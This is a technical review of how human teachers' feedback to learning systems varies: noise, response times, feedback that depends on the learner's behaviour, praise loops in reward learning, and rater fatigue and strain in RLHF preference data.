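Researchers rely on simulated people partly because they are quick and cheap, and partly because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check what the learner inferred. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a standard set of simulated teachers for testing systems that learn from comparisons. Each teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot, using a true reward function that the learner can't see. One teacher always gives the right answer. The other five each have one peculiarity:

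- The noisy teacher follows the Boltzmann model with b = 1.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer when neither clip is good enough.
- The undecided teacher calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.

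Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, one of them an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with teachers that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did poorly with teachers that gave noisy or mistaken answers. On a four-legged walking task, learners did better with a teacher that skipped questions or declared ties than with one that was always right. It may be better to let people say they can't choose than to force them to answer.

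B-Pref leaves out most of what makes people change. The noisy teacher's reliability, the mistaken teacher's error rate and the short-sighted teacher's bias are constant, and no teacher's answers depend on how long it has been working or what it answered before. The benchmark's standard teachers are also either inconsistent or biased, never both, although its code allows combinations. Lindner and El-Assady object that the teachers' flaws aren't based on data from real people or on research on cognitive biases. A method that does well on B-Pref can cope with some kinds of wrong answers, but the benchmark can't show whether the method would cope with a person whose answers change over time.

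### What response time adds

Inconsistency can help a learner because it shows how much better one option is than another. A perfectly consistent person picks A over B whether A is slightly better or far better, so their choices show only the order of the options. A Boltzmann chooser picks the worse option more often when the two are close. Chan and colleagues proved that a noisy person can therefore tell a learner far more than a perfectly rational one, provided the learner has the right model of the noise. But measuring someone's inconsistency requires many questions, and large preference datasets usually contain only one answer to each.

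The time a person takes to answer might provide the same information from a single question. Psychologists have long explained such times with the drift-diffusion model. While someone compares A with B, evidence builds up in their mind, moving towards A at one moment and towards B at the next. On average it drifts towards the better option, and it drifts faster when the difference in reward is larger. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold, at +a for A or −a for B. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that the choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with 2a in place of the reliability b. For a difference in reward v, they also give the

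average time = a · tanh(a · v) / v

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With a = 1, the model gives these values (times are in the model's own units):

| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (equal options) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the difference between two options rises from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, and a designer would need well over a hundred answers to notice. The average response time, however, falls by almost half. Sawarni and colleagues proved a general version of this result for rewards that are a weighted sum of an option's features. A learner's estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if it uses only choices, but much more slowly if it also uses response times.

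How long people take to choose can also separate reliability from strength of preference, which choices alone can't do. A hasty person with a threshold of 1 and a reward difference of 2 picks the better option 98.2% of the time, and so does a cautious person with a threshold of 2 and a reward difference of 1. But the cautious person takes four times as long, because they wait for more evidence and gather it more slowly.

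Most of the good results so far come from simulated response times. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on real pairs of AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the times with a scoring program and the drift-diffusion formulas. Their method beat one that used choices alone, as one would expect when the simulated people follow the model exactly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It only ranks a person's answers from fastest to slowest and treats the faster ones as stronger preferences. With simulated times, it matched a choice-only model while using 61 to 83% as much data.

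Real response times, however, were not a useful sign of preference strength when Kaufmann and colleagues tried their method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. They suspect this was because raters also had to say how strong each preference was, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices, which made the recorded times longer. Agreement among the four raters who judged each pair worked better, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. This fits the kidney study, where participants also disagreed most with one another on the scenarios on which they contradicted themselves.

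Echenique and colleagues had more success with simpler questions. They tried to recover a group's average preference from anonymous answers, using 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, choices alone levelled off at about 0.993 and choices with response times reached 0.998. The gain was small because choices alone were already nearly perfect.

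### Slow for other reasons

A rater may answer slowly for reasons other than a close call, such as a long text, an interruption or a generally slow pace. Sawarni and colleagues allow for a fixed delay while the person takes in the options, but note that for text this delay may depend on the text itself. Kaufmann and colleagues rank each person's answers separately, which removes differences in speed between people but not the effect of a distraction during a single question. Keswani and colleagues discarded extreme times, which catches cases where the rater left the room but not those where the rater was only partly paying attention. None of these experiments included deliberate distractions to measure how much harm they do.

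Fast answers may be the greater danger. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* assumes that everyone has the same threshold, as do Echenique and colleagues, who acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. A careless rater's real threshold is lower, so they answer quickly and inconsistently. A learner that assumes a common threshold will treat their speed as a sign of strong preferences and give the most weight to the least considered answers. The kidney study hints at this problem, as participants whose answers and models were both unstable answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models. One safeguard is to repeat a few questions, since a rater with strong preferences will give the same quick answer again and a careless one often won't.

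## Feedback that depends on how the learner is behaving

Even a careful teacher with a settled opinion may answer the same question differently the second time, because the learner may have improved in the meantime. A step that once earned praise may now earn a scolding. Such policy-dependent feedback looks like a mistake if people intend a reward as something for the learner to collect, like the thermostat's point for a warm room, but it looks reasonable if they intend something closer to a comment on how the learner is doing.

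### What people mean by a reward

For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal built a video game in which a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake. The kitchen has five objects (flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray) and about 10,000 possible states. Eighteen people trained Sophie by dragging the mouse to send messages with values between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

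Fifteen of the 18 tried anyway, sending rewards about the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of the robot. An empty bowl on the shelf gave them nothing to reward, so they could only have meant "use that next". The learning program could not interpret the rewards that way and treated them as feedback on what had already happened.

On average, 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so the robot's progress doesn't explain this. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because it had no visible effect. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites a later experiment that supports the first idea. Trainers used the ordinary reward less for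 encouragement when they had a separate button for it.

The trainers also adjusted to the robot. The researchers had expected feedback to decline as trainers got used to the task, but it rose over the first three quarters of training, and some trainers ended up sending about one message per action. In interviews, trainers said they had realised that their feedback was helping even when the robot didn't react at once. Many stopped sending messages about particular objects because these didn't seem to work, and in fact the program treated them like any other message. The amount of feedback therefore depends partly on how trainers think the learner learns.

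In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested two explanations of how teachers use rewards. A teacher might use a reward as an incentive to repeat an action, or as information that the action was right, expecting the learner to work out the desired behaviour from there. In *Punishment* (2020), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found signs that the second explanation holds for punishment. People expected a punishment that communicated disapproval but involved no loss for the recipient to work as well as one that imposed a real loss.

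### Positive reward cycles

Feedback given as reward looks the same as feedback given as information in a simple task such as pressing a lever. To tell them apart, Ho and colleagues used a garden laid out as a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, avoiding the four flowerbed tiles. Teachers could give a mild electric shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (0.5), biscuits (1), or any value in between.

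Suppose a dog's teacher praises every correct step, including a step out of the flowerbed and back onto the path, scolds every step into the flowerbed, and gives a biscuit at the house. A dog that treats this feedback as information will learn the route, but one that wants as much reward as possible can do better. From the last tile before the house, it can step down into the flowerbed (−0.5), left onto the path (+0.5), up (+0.5) and right (+0.5), which returns it to the same tile with a net reward of 1.

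This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the learner back to its starting point with a net gain. The session ends at the house, so the dog can collect the biscuit only once, but it can walk the loop forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, endless looping is worth about 2.1 and the biscuit is worth 1, so a dog that maximises praise never goes into the house.

People do create such loops. In the first experiment, 39 people each gave feedback on 24 single moves, and 36 of them created at least one positive cycle. About 15 gave roughly the feedback described above. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by walking back and forth. The researchers then compared a scale with only physical consequences, from shocks to biscuits, to one with only words, and found no detectable difference.

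A real teacher might notice the problem and fix it by praising the dog less for steps it had already mastered. The 37 teachers who gave smaller rewards as their scripted pupil improved did this to some extent, but not enough. On the last day, the script sent the dog round a longer loop with four correct steps and two wrong ones, and the teachers' feedback still added up to +0.67 on average. When Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 41 new people and seven perfect days in a row, the total for the loop fell to 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, though people still praised the correct steps. A shorter loop with only one wrong step could well still have had a positive total.

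The last experiments used real learning programs instead of scripted learners. In each of three versions, 180 people trained a virtual dog or an imaginary four-year-old controlled by one of these programs. Some programs maximised reward, while others treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught both types to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the second type to finish the task.

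A simulated teacher was able to train the reward-maximising programs within the same ten days by giving a large reward at the goal, none for intermediate steps, and punishments for going backwards or into the flowerbed. Human teachers didn't switch to this method. They praised the reward-maximising programs for intermediate steps as much as they praised the other programs, and sometimes slightly more. In general, people were worse at teaching the task to programs that were better at maximising reward.

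This is strong evidence that people intend rewards as information. It also suggests a limit on policy dependence, because these teachers did not withdraw more praise when the learner circled.

One way to protect a learner from the loops is to discount future praise heavily, which Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found necessary in tasks that end at a goal. In the garden example, a γ of 0.5 gives the loop a slightly negative value, so the dog goes into the house. TAMER, the program that learned Tetris from key presses, discounts future praise completely, with a γ of 0. It considers only the feedback it expects for its next action, and so relies on the teacher to think ahead.

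Another option is to restart the task after each success instead of ending it, so that reaching the goal no longer cuts off praise. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, found that this reduced the problem and let people train a learner that planned ahead. But the problem returned when the learner updated its estimates more often for nearby situations than for distant ones. InstructGPT's training avoided this kind of loop because each episode was a single answer.

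### The same step after good and bad behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on the learner's usual behaviour by keeping the step being judged the same and varying what came before it. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight through the green, "alright" dogs avoided it but took a detour, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each worker which type of dog they had and showed them examples of all three.

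Each participant watched three walks and gave feedback after every step, on a scale from −50 to 50. The first two walks matched the dog's type, but every dog took the detour on the third. The first step of that third walk was identical for everyone, but the mean feedback on it was +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for dogs that had been alright and −10.8 for dogs that had been good.

A fixed reward function can't give the same step a positive score in one group and a negative score in another. Tiredness is also an unlikely explanation after only three short walks. The effect wasn't universal, though. In the "bad" group, the median was 24, far above the mean of 9.8, so some people must have punished the dog severely even though it had improved. Participants had also read a label for the dog's ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of watching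 the dog.

Other evidence suggests that watching is enough to learn how skilled a pupil is. In Ho and colleagues' garden, the teachers of the scripted dog received no label, but their daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. They were less accurate about how much it had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.44. (In their first report on the same teachers, in 2015, Ho and colleagues had put this at 0.85.)

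### The advantage model

MacGlashan and colleagues explain these results with the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and V is the value of the learner's usual behaviour in that state, so the teacher scores an action by how much better or worse it is than what the learner usually does.

A little algebra shows why praise fades. Suppose there are two actions, a good one worth g and a bad one worth b, and the learner picks the good one with probability p. Then

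V = p·g + (1 − p)·b,

and subtracting this from the value of each action gives

A(good) = (1 − p)(g − b) and A(bad) = −p(g − b).

As the learner takes the good action more often, p approaches 1 and praise for that action shrinks to zero, which would explain why some satisfied Cobot users stopped pressing "reward". Meanwhile, the punishment for a lapse grows until it equals the full difference between the two actions.

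When a learner has three actions to choose from, the same action can earn praise at first and punishment later. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the learner picks its favourite 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The table shows the middle action's advantage alongside the feedback people gave on the dog's detour. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order can be compared.

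| The learner's usual action | V | Advantage of the middle action | Mean feedback on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (0) | 0.15 | +4.85 | +9.8 |
| Middle (5) | 5.00 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Best (10) | 9.85 | −4.85 | −10.8 |

The model predicts the first row correctly. In the second row, it predicts almost no feedback, but people gave a clear punishment. It also predicts the harshest feedback in the third row, but the average was harsher in the second. The difference between those two rows may be due to chance, because only the "bad" group differed reliably from the other two. The punishment in the second row is less likely to be due to chance, since the feedback there was reliably below zero.

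One possible explanation is that teachers compare an action with a standard somewhere between the learner's usual behaviour and the ideal. If the standard is 30% of the way to the ideal, the signs of the feedback match the data in all three cases: the middle action earns +2 when the learner usually picks the worst action, −1.5 when it usually picks the middle action and −5 when it usually picks the best.

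Teachers may also have been reacting to their own earlier feedback. Those with an "alright" dog had seen it take the same detour twice and could have punished it both times. A third detour could look like disobedience, while a first detour by a dog that had always done well could look like a mistake. This would explain why the "alright" group was at least as harsh as the "good" group. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some teachers watch the first two walks without being able to give feedback.

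### Learning from feedback that fades

A program called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) puts the advantage model to use. It builds on actor-critic methods, in which one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than usual. That estimate is an estimate of the advantage. If people's feedback already measures the advantage, they can replace the critic. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot, that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. Each cycle went as follows:

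1. The robot takes an action a in state s, following its policy π. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ.
2. The program looks back six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, because people need between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react to what they see.
3. It calculates which change in θ would make that earlier action more likely, written ∇π(s, a), and divides it by the action's current probability. It adds the result to a running total called an eligibility trace, after first shrinking the old total by 5%: e ← 0.95e + ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a).
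4. It adds up any feedback f that has just arrived and adjusts the policy: θ ← θ + α·f·e, where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

Praise makes recent actions more likely, punishment makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. The trace is needed because a person can't judge thirty actions a second. It shrinks by 5% at each step, so an action's share of the credit halves about every 0.45 seconds. The trainer's controller also had a button for a larger reward of +4, which used a second trace. Going by its settings, credit in that trace took almost four minutes to halve. Since each training session lasted less than two minutes, pressing this button rewarded nearly everything the robot had done so far.

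The division in step 3 matters because the learner takes common actions more often, and they would otherwise receive more than their share of the credit. It also makes COACH insensitive to the teacher's changing standards, as the earlier example of the joke-telling program illustrates. The beginner got +5 for a good joke and −5 for a bad one, and the expert got +1 and −9. Let θ be the probability of telling a good joke. When the program tells one, which happens with probability θ, the push on θ is the feedback divided by θ. When it tells a bad one, the push is in the opposite direction and the program divides by 1 − θ. The probabilities cancel, and the average push is

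feedback on a good joke − feedback on a bad joke.

A teacher can raise or lower the standard for all actions in a state by the same amount without changing the direction in which COACH learns on average. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that the program converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage or the advantage plus any amount that is the same for every action in the state.

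TAMER instead treats feedback as a fixed value for each action in each state, and adjusts its prediction towards whatever the teacher has just given. It then picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. In the earlier example with actions worth 0, 5 and 10, a teacher who follows the advantage model gives the middle action about +5 while the learner is performing badly. Later, the best action becomes a habit and its praise drops towards 0. TAMER's prediction for the best action falls below 5, and the program goes back to the middle one. The teacher has to punish the middle action before the program returns to the best one, which the teacher may have thought the program had already learned.

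MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on the robot. Using TAMER, they trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, with a rapid burst of rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier burst that it lowered the predicted reward for staying below the predicted reward for moving. In COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

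COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, such as following a ball or backing away from it. In one case, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then pressed the +4 button. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours, although it tended to forget earlier lessons. It failed at the other two, which involved combining skills.

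This comparison favours COACH, though, because the only trainer was a co-author of the paper who deliberately used fading praise. The results show that COACH can exploit this kind of feedback, but not that ordinary people give enough of it for COACH to be the better choice. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that in tests with simulated feedback, the success of such algorithms depended critically on whether the feedback matched each algorithm's assumptions. It also reports that Deep TAMER, a later version of TAMER, learned to perform a task better than its trainers could, so an inaccurate model of the teacher doesn't always prevent good results.

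### What silence means

In COACH, silence has no effect. This suits a teacher who has stopped responding because the learner is doing well, but it wastes information if the teacher uses silence to signal a mistake. Dog trainers often do this by giving treats for correct behaviour and nothing for mistakes.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports how often trainers responded to correct and incorrect actions in 227 online training sessions. In 125 sessions, trainers usually responded to correct actions but not to incorrect ones. In 93, they usually responded to both. In only 6 sessions did they respond mainly to incorrect actions, and in 3 they rarely responded to either.

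Their program SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) interprets silence according to the trainer's habits. It assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems incorrect with probability μ₋. The chance of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action, and εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after an incorrect one.

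The next table shows this for a trainer who misjudges 10% of actions. The last column assumes that the learner initially thought the action had a 50% chance of being correct.

| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence if correct | Silence if incorrect | Chance the action was correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 82% | 18% |
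| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| Rarely responds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Silence from a trainer who mostly gives rewards is quite strong evidence of a mistake, with odds of about 4.6 to 1. An explicit reward or punishment gives odds of 9 to 1 under the same assumptions.

A related program, I-SABL, doesn't need to know the trainer's habits in advance. It estimates them during training, using explicit feedback to get some idea of which actions are correct. If the trainer is often silent after actions that seem wrong, but seldom after those that seem right, silence probably means disapproval. In Loftin and colleagues' user studies, the two programs needed less feedback than programs that treated feedback as a number to maximise.

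Cederborg and colleagues tried telling people how a program would interpret their silence. Their 26 volunteers judged videos of the game Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Without any instruction about silence, the volunteers gave no response about 30% of the time. The researchers then told half of them that the program would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the videos they had already seen, so the moves were the same but looked different.

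A game-playing program then learned from each set of judgements. On one of the two boards, its average score over 1,000 games was 354 without a teacher and 413 with people's original judgements. It was 410 when people believed that silence meant "bad" and 371 when they believed that it meant "good". The scores on the other board followed the same order, with smaller differences. A likely reason for the lower score is that the "silence means good" instructions told people to press "correct" only when they were sure an action was the best one, so they may have confirmed fewer reasonable moves. However, all participants gave their original judgements first, so practice or boredom could also have affected the later ones.

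The volunteers' original judgements were also more useful than those of a simulated teacher that knew a winning strategy. The simulated teacher's judgements led to a score of 372. It marked any departure from its own strategy as bad, including moves that would also have won, while the volunteers seem to have been more willing to accept different ways of winning.

Policy dependence creates a problem for SABL, which assumes that the trainer's habits don't depend on how well the learner is doing. *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) points out that trainers' strategies may shift during training, and cites evidence that neutral responses become more common. Suppose a trainer gives mostly rewards, but gradually stops praising a behaviour the learner has mastered. In the table, this trainer has moved from the second row to the fourth, where silence means nothing. A program that still assumes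 the second row will count every silence as a sign of error. Ten silences from a satisfied trainer would outweigh six earlier rewards, and the program would start to lose confidence in a correct behaviour. To avoid this, it would have to update its estimate of the trainer's habits as the learner improves.

### Ratings, comparisons and chatbots

The advantage model has an encouraging implication for systems that learn from comparisons. Suppose a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and judges each by how much it improves on the chatbot's usual answer. The rater's preference then depends on

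A(s, a) − A(s, b) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) − (Q(s, b) − V(s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels out the usual standard, V(s). If the chatbot improves, both answers will seem less impressive, but the rater will still prefer the better one. Q also doesn't depend on what the chatbot would have done next, because the episode ends with the answer.

A thumbs-up or a score out of ten has no such protection. An answer that got eight out of ten from a user of last year's chatbot might get five from the same user today, and a reward model trained on both scores would treat the difference as noise or a change in taste. Some comparisons also lack this protection. If two clips of a robot start in different states, their values of V can differ and won't cancel. And if raters can reject both answers as too poor to compare, their standard for "too poor" may rise as the learner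 improves.

The five-second comparisons that Ji and Chen use offer some protection for scores, since a learner's usual standard can hardly change in that time.

An experiment like the one with the virtual dogs would be easy to run with a chatbot. Each rater would see a series of poor, mediocre or excellent answers, all supposedly from the same system, followed by a mediocre answer that is the same for every rater. They would score this last answer and compare it with a fixed alternative. If the advantage model is right, the earlier answers will affect the scores but not the comparisons. If the comparisons also shift, the cause must be something that doesn't cancel out when two answers are compared, such as a change in what raters notice or want.

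A teacher's standard depends on what the teacher thinks the learner usually does. Participants in the garden experiment could work out what the learner usually did because they watched every step a single dog took. A chatbot's user sees only their own conversations and may not know when the company has updated the system. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) observes that researchers have paid more attention to how systems learn from feedback than to whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy. A user who wrongly believes the chatbot has improved may mark down an answer that is as good as the one they praised last month.

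## Fatigue and loss of attention

Fatigue can make a teacher's answers worse after three hours of answering, even when the task, the learner and the teacher's standards stay the same. Because fatigue goes away with rest, a rater who contradicts herself late in the afternoon but is consistent again the next morning has probably not changed her preferences. A designer can therefore give less weight to the late answers.

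A tired teacher may give less feedback or worse feedback. If the teacher presses the praise button less often or logs off early, the learner gets fewer answers, but they are as good as before, so reliability b in the Boltzmann model stays the same. If the teacher keeps clicking without reading, the learner gets the usual number of answers, but some are guesses, so b falls. A drop in the amount of feedback is easy to spot in a log of key presses, while guesses are harder to spot because they look like any other answer.

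### Radiologists over a working day

Psychologists call the decline in attention and accuracy during long monitoring tasks the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to experts who check cases for an AI system. The paper mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load was 50. This single case is weak evidence that fatigue causes errors, since radiologists also make mistakes on quiet days.

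*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites two larger studies. In the first, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. The second compared 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions reviewed by senior staff. The two versions generally became less similar as the day went on, except around midday, when they became more similar for a while. This recovery got smaller towards the end of the week.

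Fatigue would explain a recovery around lunchtime, whereas the effects of learning or a change of mind would not reverse over lunch. But similarity measures how much the senior staff rewrote, not how accurate the trainee was. The senior staff may have been tired too, and if they let mistakes through, the trainees' decline would look smaller than it was.

### Two hundred pictures in a row

The best data on single sessions come from CIFAR-10H, a set of labels for small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Each of 2,571 crowdworkers labelled 200 images in a row, with ten attention checks mixed in. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, and only 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first half and the second. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the drops. Chance may explain a few, because a worker with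 a steady accuracy of 85% would show a drop that large about 2% of the time.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* examines three of the 18 workers in detail. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then started failing badly. Worker 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy around the hundredth image, then returned to the earlier level with no recorded break. Worker 54 improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Several of the others answered at close to chance for most of the session, which suggests that they were never paying attention.

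None of this proves fatigue, because nobody gave these workers a rest and then tested them again. Worker 454 may have been tired, bored, or in a hurry to get paid. Worker 1004's lapse looks more like a distraction. Counting only the large drops also doesn't show whether the typical worker got slightly worse.

### Weeks of tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training round to 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer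 runs as a sign that the students were labelling without paying close attention.

Fatigue could explain these runs of the same label, but the runs are still short. Drawing labels at random, in the proportions of the finished dataset, would produce runs of about 1.6 labels on average. A batch with more neutral tweets would lengthen the runs even if every annotator were alert.

The decline also took place over more than two months, so it has more in common with the instability between sessions in the kidney study than with fatigue within a single session. The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students had labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches coincided with deadlines and end-of-semester work, and the students spread them over more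 days. But all three labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, which would be unlikely if they were working alone. They may have been sitting together, in which case some of the near-perfect agreement could have come from talking.

### Two annotators who held steady

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found little sign of decline. Two of the researchers each read 1,000 passages containing "rather than" from language technology papers and marked the uses that annoyed them. They worked through two batches in random order. In each batch, 40 early passages appeared again later without being labelled as repeats.

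One annotator labelled 76% of the repeats the same way both times, and the other 84%. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Only nine of the 160 total repeats changed to or from "annoying".

The first annotator's rate of annoyance was flat after the first fifth of the work. The second annotator's rate for recent papers was flat within each batch but jumped from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the jump, because this annotator did the two batches on different days and had rested in between. A more likely explanation is that the researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began and knew better what to look for.

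Both annotators were experienced researchers working on their own question, so they had more reason to care than most paid raters do. The study also measures consistency rather than accuracy, because there is no correct answer about what annoys someone.

These studies also don't involve people comparing chatbot answers for pay. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets available for analysis usually lack information on breaks, workload and time on task. Without this information, outsiders can't check whether accuracy falls during a rater's shift.

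### What a hidden decline costs

Even if few raters decline sharply, those who do can waste a lot of information. Suppose a rater answers 200 yes-or-no questions, with each answer correct half the time. The rater is 95% accurate on the first 120 and 60% accurate on the last 80, much like a milder version of worker 454. One bit is the information in a fully reliable answer to such a question. If the rater's accuracy is p, each answer carries

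1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

At p = 0.5 this is zero, because a coin toss carries no information. The table shows what the learner gets.

| Answers | Accuracy | Bits per answer | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 | 95% | 0.71 | 86 |
| Last 80 | 60% | 0.03 | 2 |
| All 200, treated as equally reliable | 81% | 0.30 | 60 |

A learner that accounts for when the teacher's accuracy fell gets 88 bits of information from the answers. One that assumes a constant 81% accuracy gets only 60, because it gives the early answers too little weight and the late ones too much. Discarding the last 80 answers would leave it with 86 bits. So if a tired teacher stops instead of continuing, the learner loses only 2 bits when it would have accounted for the decline, and gains 26 when it would have assumed constant accuracy. A fresh rater could have supplied 57 bits on those last 80 questions.

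### When many raters shift in the same direction

The example assumes that a tired rater's mistakes are random, but working conditions could also push raters' judgements in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain, for example from reading about violence and self-harm, may come to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

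Let p₀ be the probability that a rater in a normal state prefers answer A to answer B. Let f be the fraction of labels that come from raters in the altered state, and δ the amount by which that state changes the probability. The probability in the pooled data is then

p̄ = (1 − f) · p₀ + f · (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f · δ.

Suppose raters would normally pick A 48% of the time, strain raises that rate by 15 percentage points, and a fifth of the labels come from strained raters. The share of all labels that favour A is then 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.51, a majority. As with any bias that raters share, collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't return the figure to 48%.

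Pure guessing can't reverse a preference like this, because a guesser picks A half the time. δ is then 0.5 − p₀, which moves the pooled figure towards 50% but never past it.

The shift remains even if every rater works independently, as long as they are biased in the same direction. A second problem arises if raters who share an office or an employer also tend to make the same mistakes, because their answers then amount to fewer separate opinions. For groups of 200 raters with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. They chose the 0.1 for illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for raters in RLHF.

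The shift in the labels carries over to the reward model. If it moves the pooled preference for one answer from 50% to 53%, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the shift. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

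This is a hypothesis with a plan for an audit, and there are no measurements of f or δ. Most of the public evidence of strain concerns content moderators, who may not be the people who compare chatbot answers. One prediction is that raters prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing material, but only the companies and their contractors have the data to test this. Outsiders can test a second prediction, that affected chatbots will be especially comforting about trauma and loneliness but ordinary on neutral questions. A negative result would be more informative than a positive one, which would be weak evidence because a company might have trained its chatbot to behave that way on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that their claim loses support if preferences stay stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and rating instructions.

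Such strain would fit the definition of fatigue only in part, since a week off may not undo it.

### Checks, breaks and weights

The simplest remedy is to mix in questions with known answers, but a pass mark for the whole session can miss a late decline. Half of the 18 CIFAR-10H workers with large drops had passed the official attention checks, which required 75%. With ten checks spread evenly over the session, and no easier than the other questions, the rater in the example above would get about eight right on average and reach 75% roughly seven times in ten. Looking at when the failures happened helps, although four checks in the last 80 questions provide little evidence.

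Repeated questions do not need a known answer, so they also work for preferences. Random ordering, which Zamaraeva and colleagues used, is another easy precaution. If the annotators became more easily annoyed over time, this would affect old and new papers about equally, and the comparison between them would still be fair.

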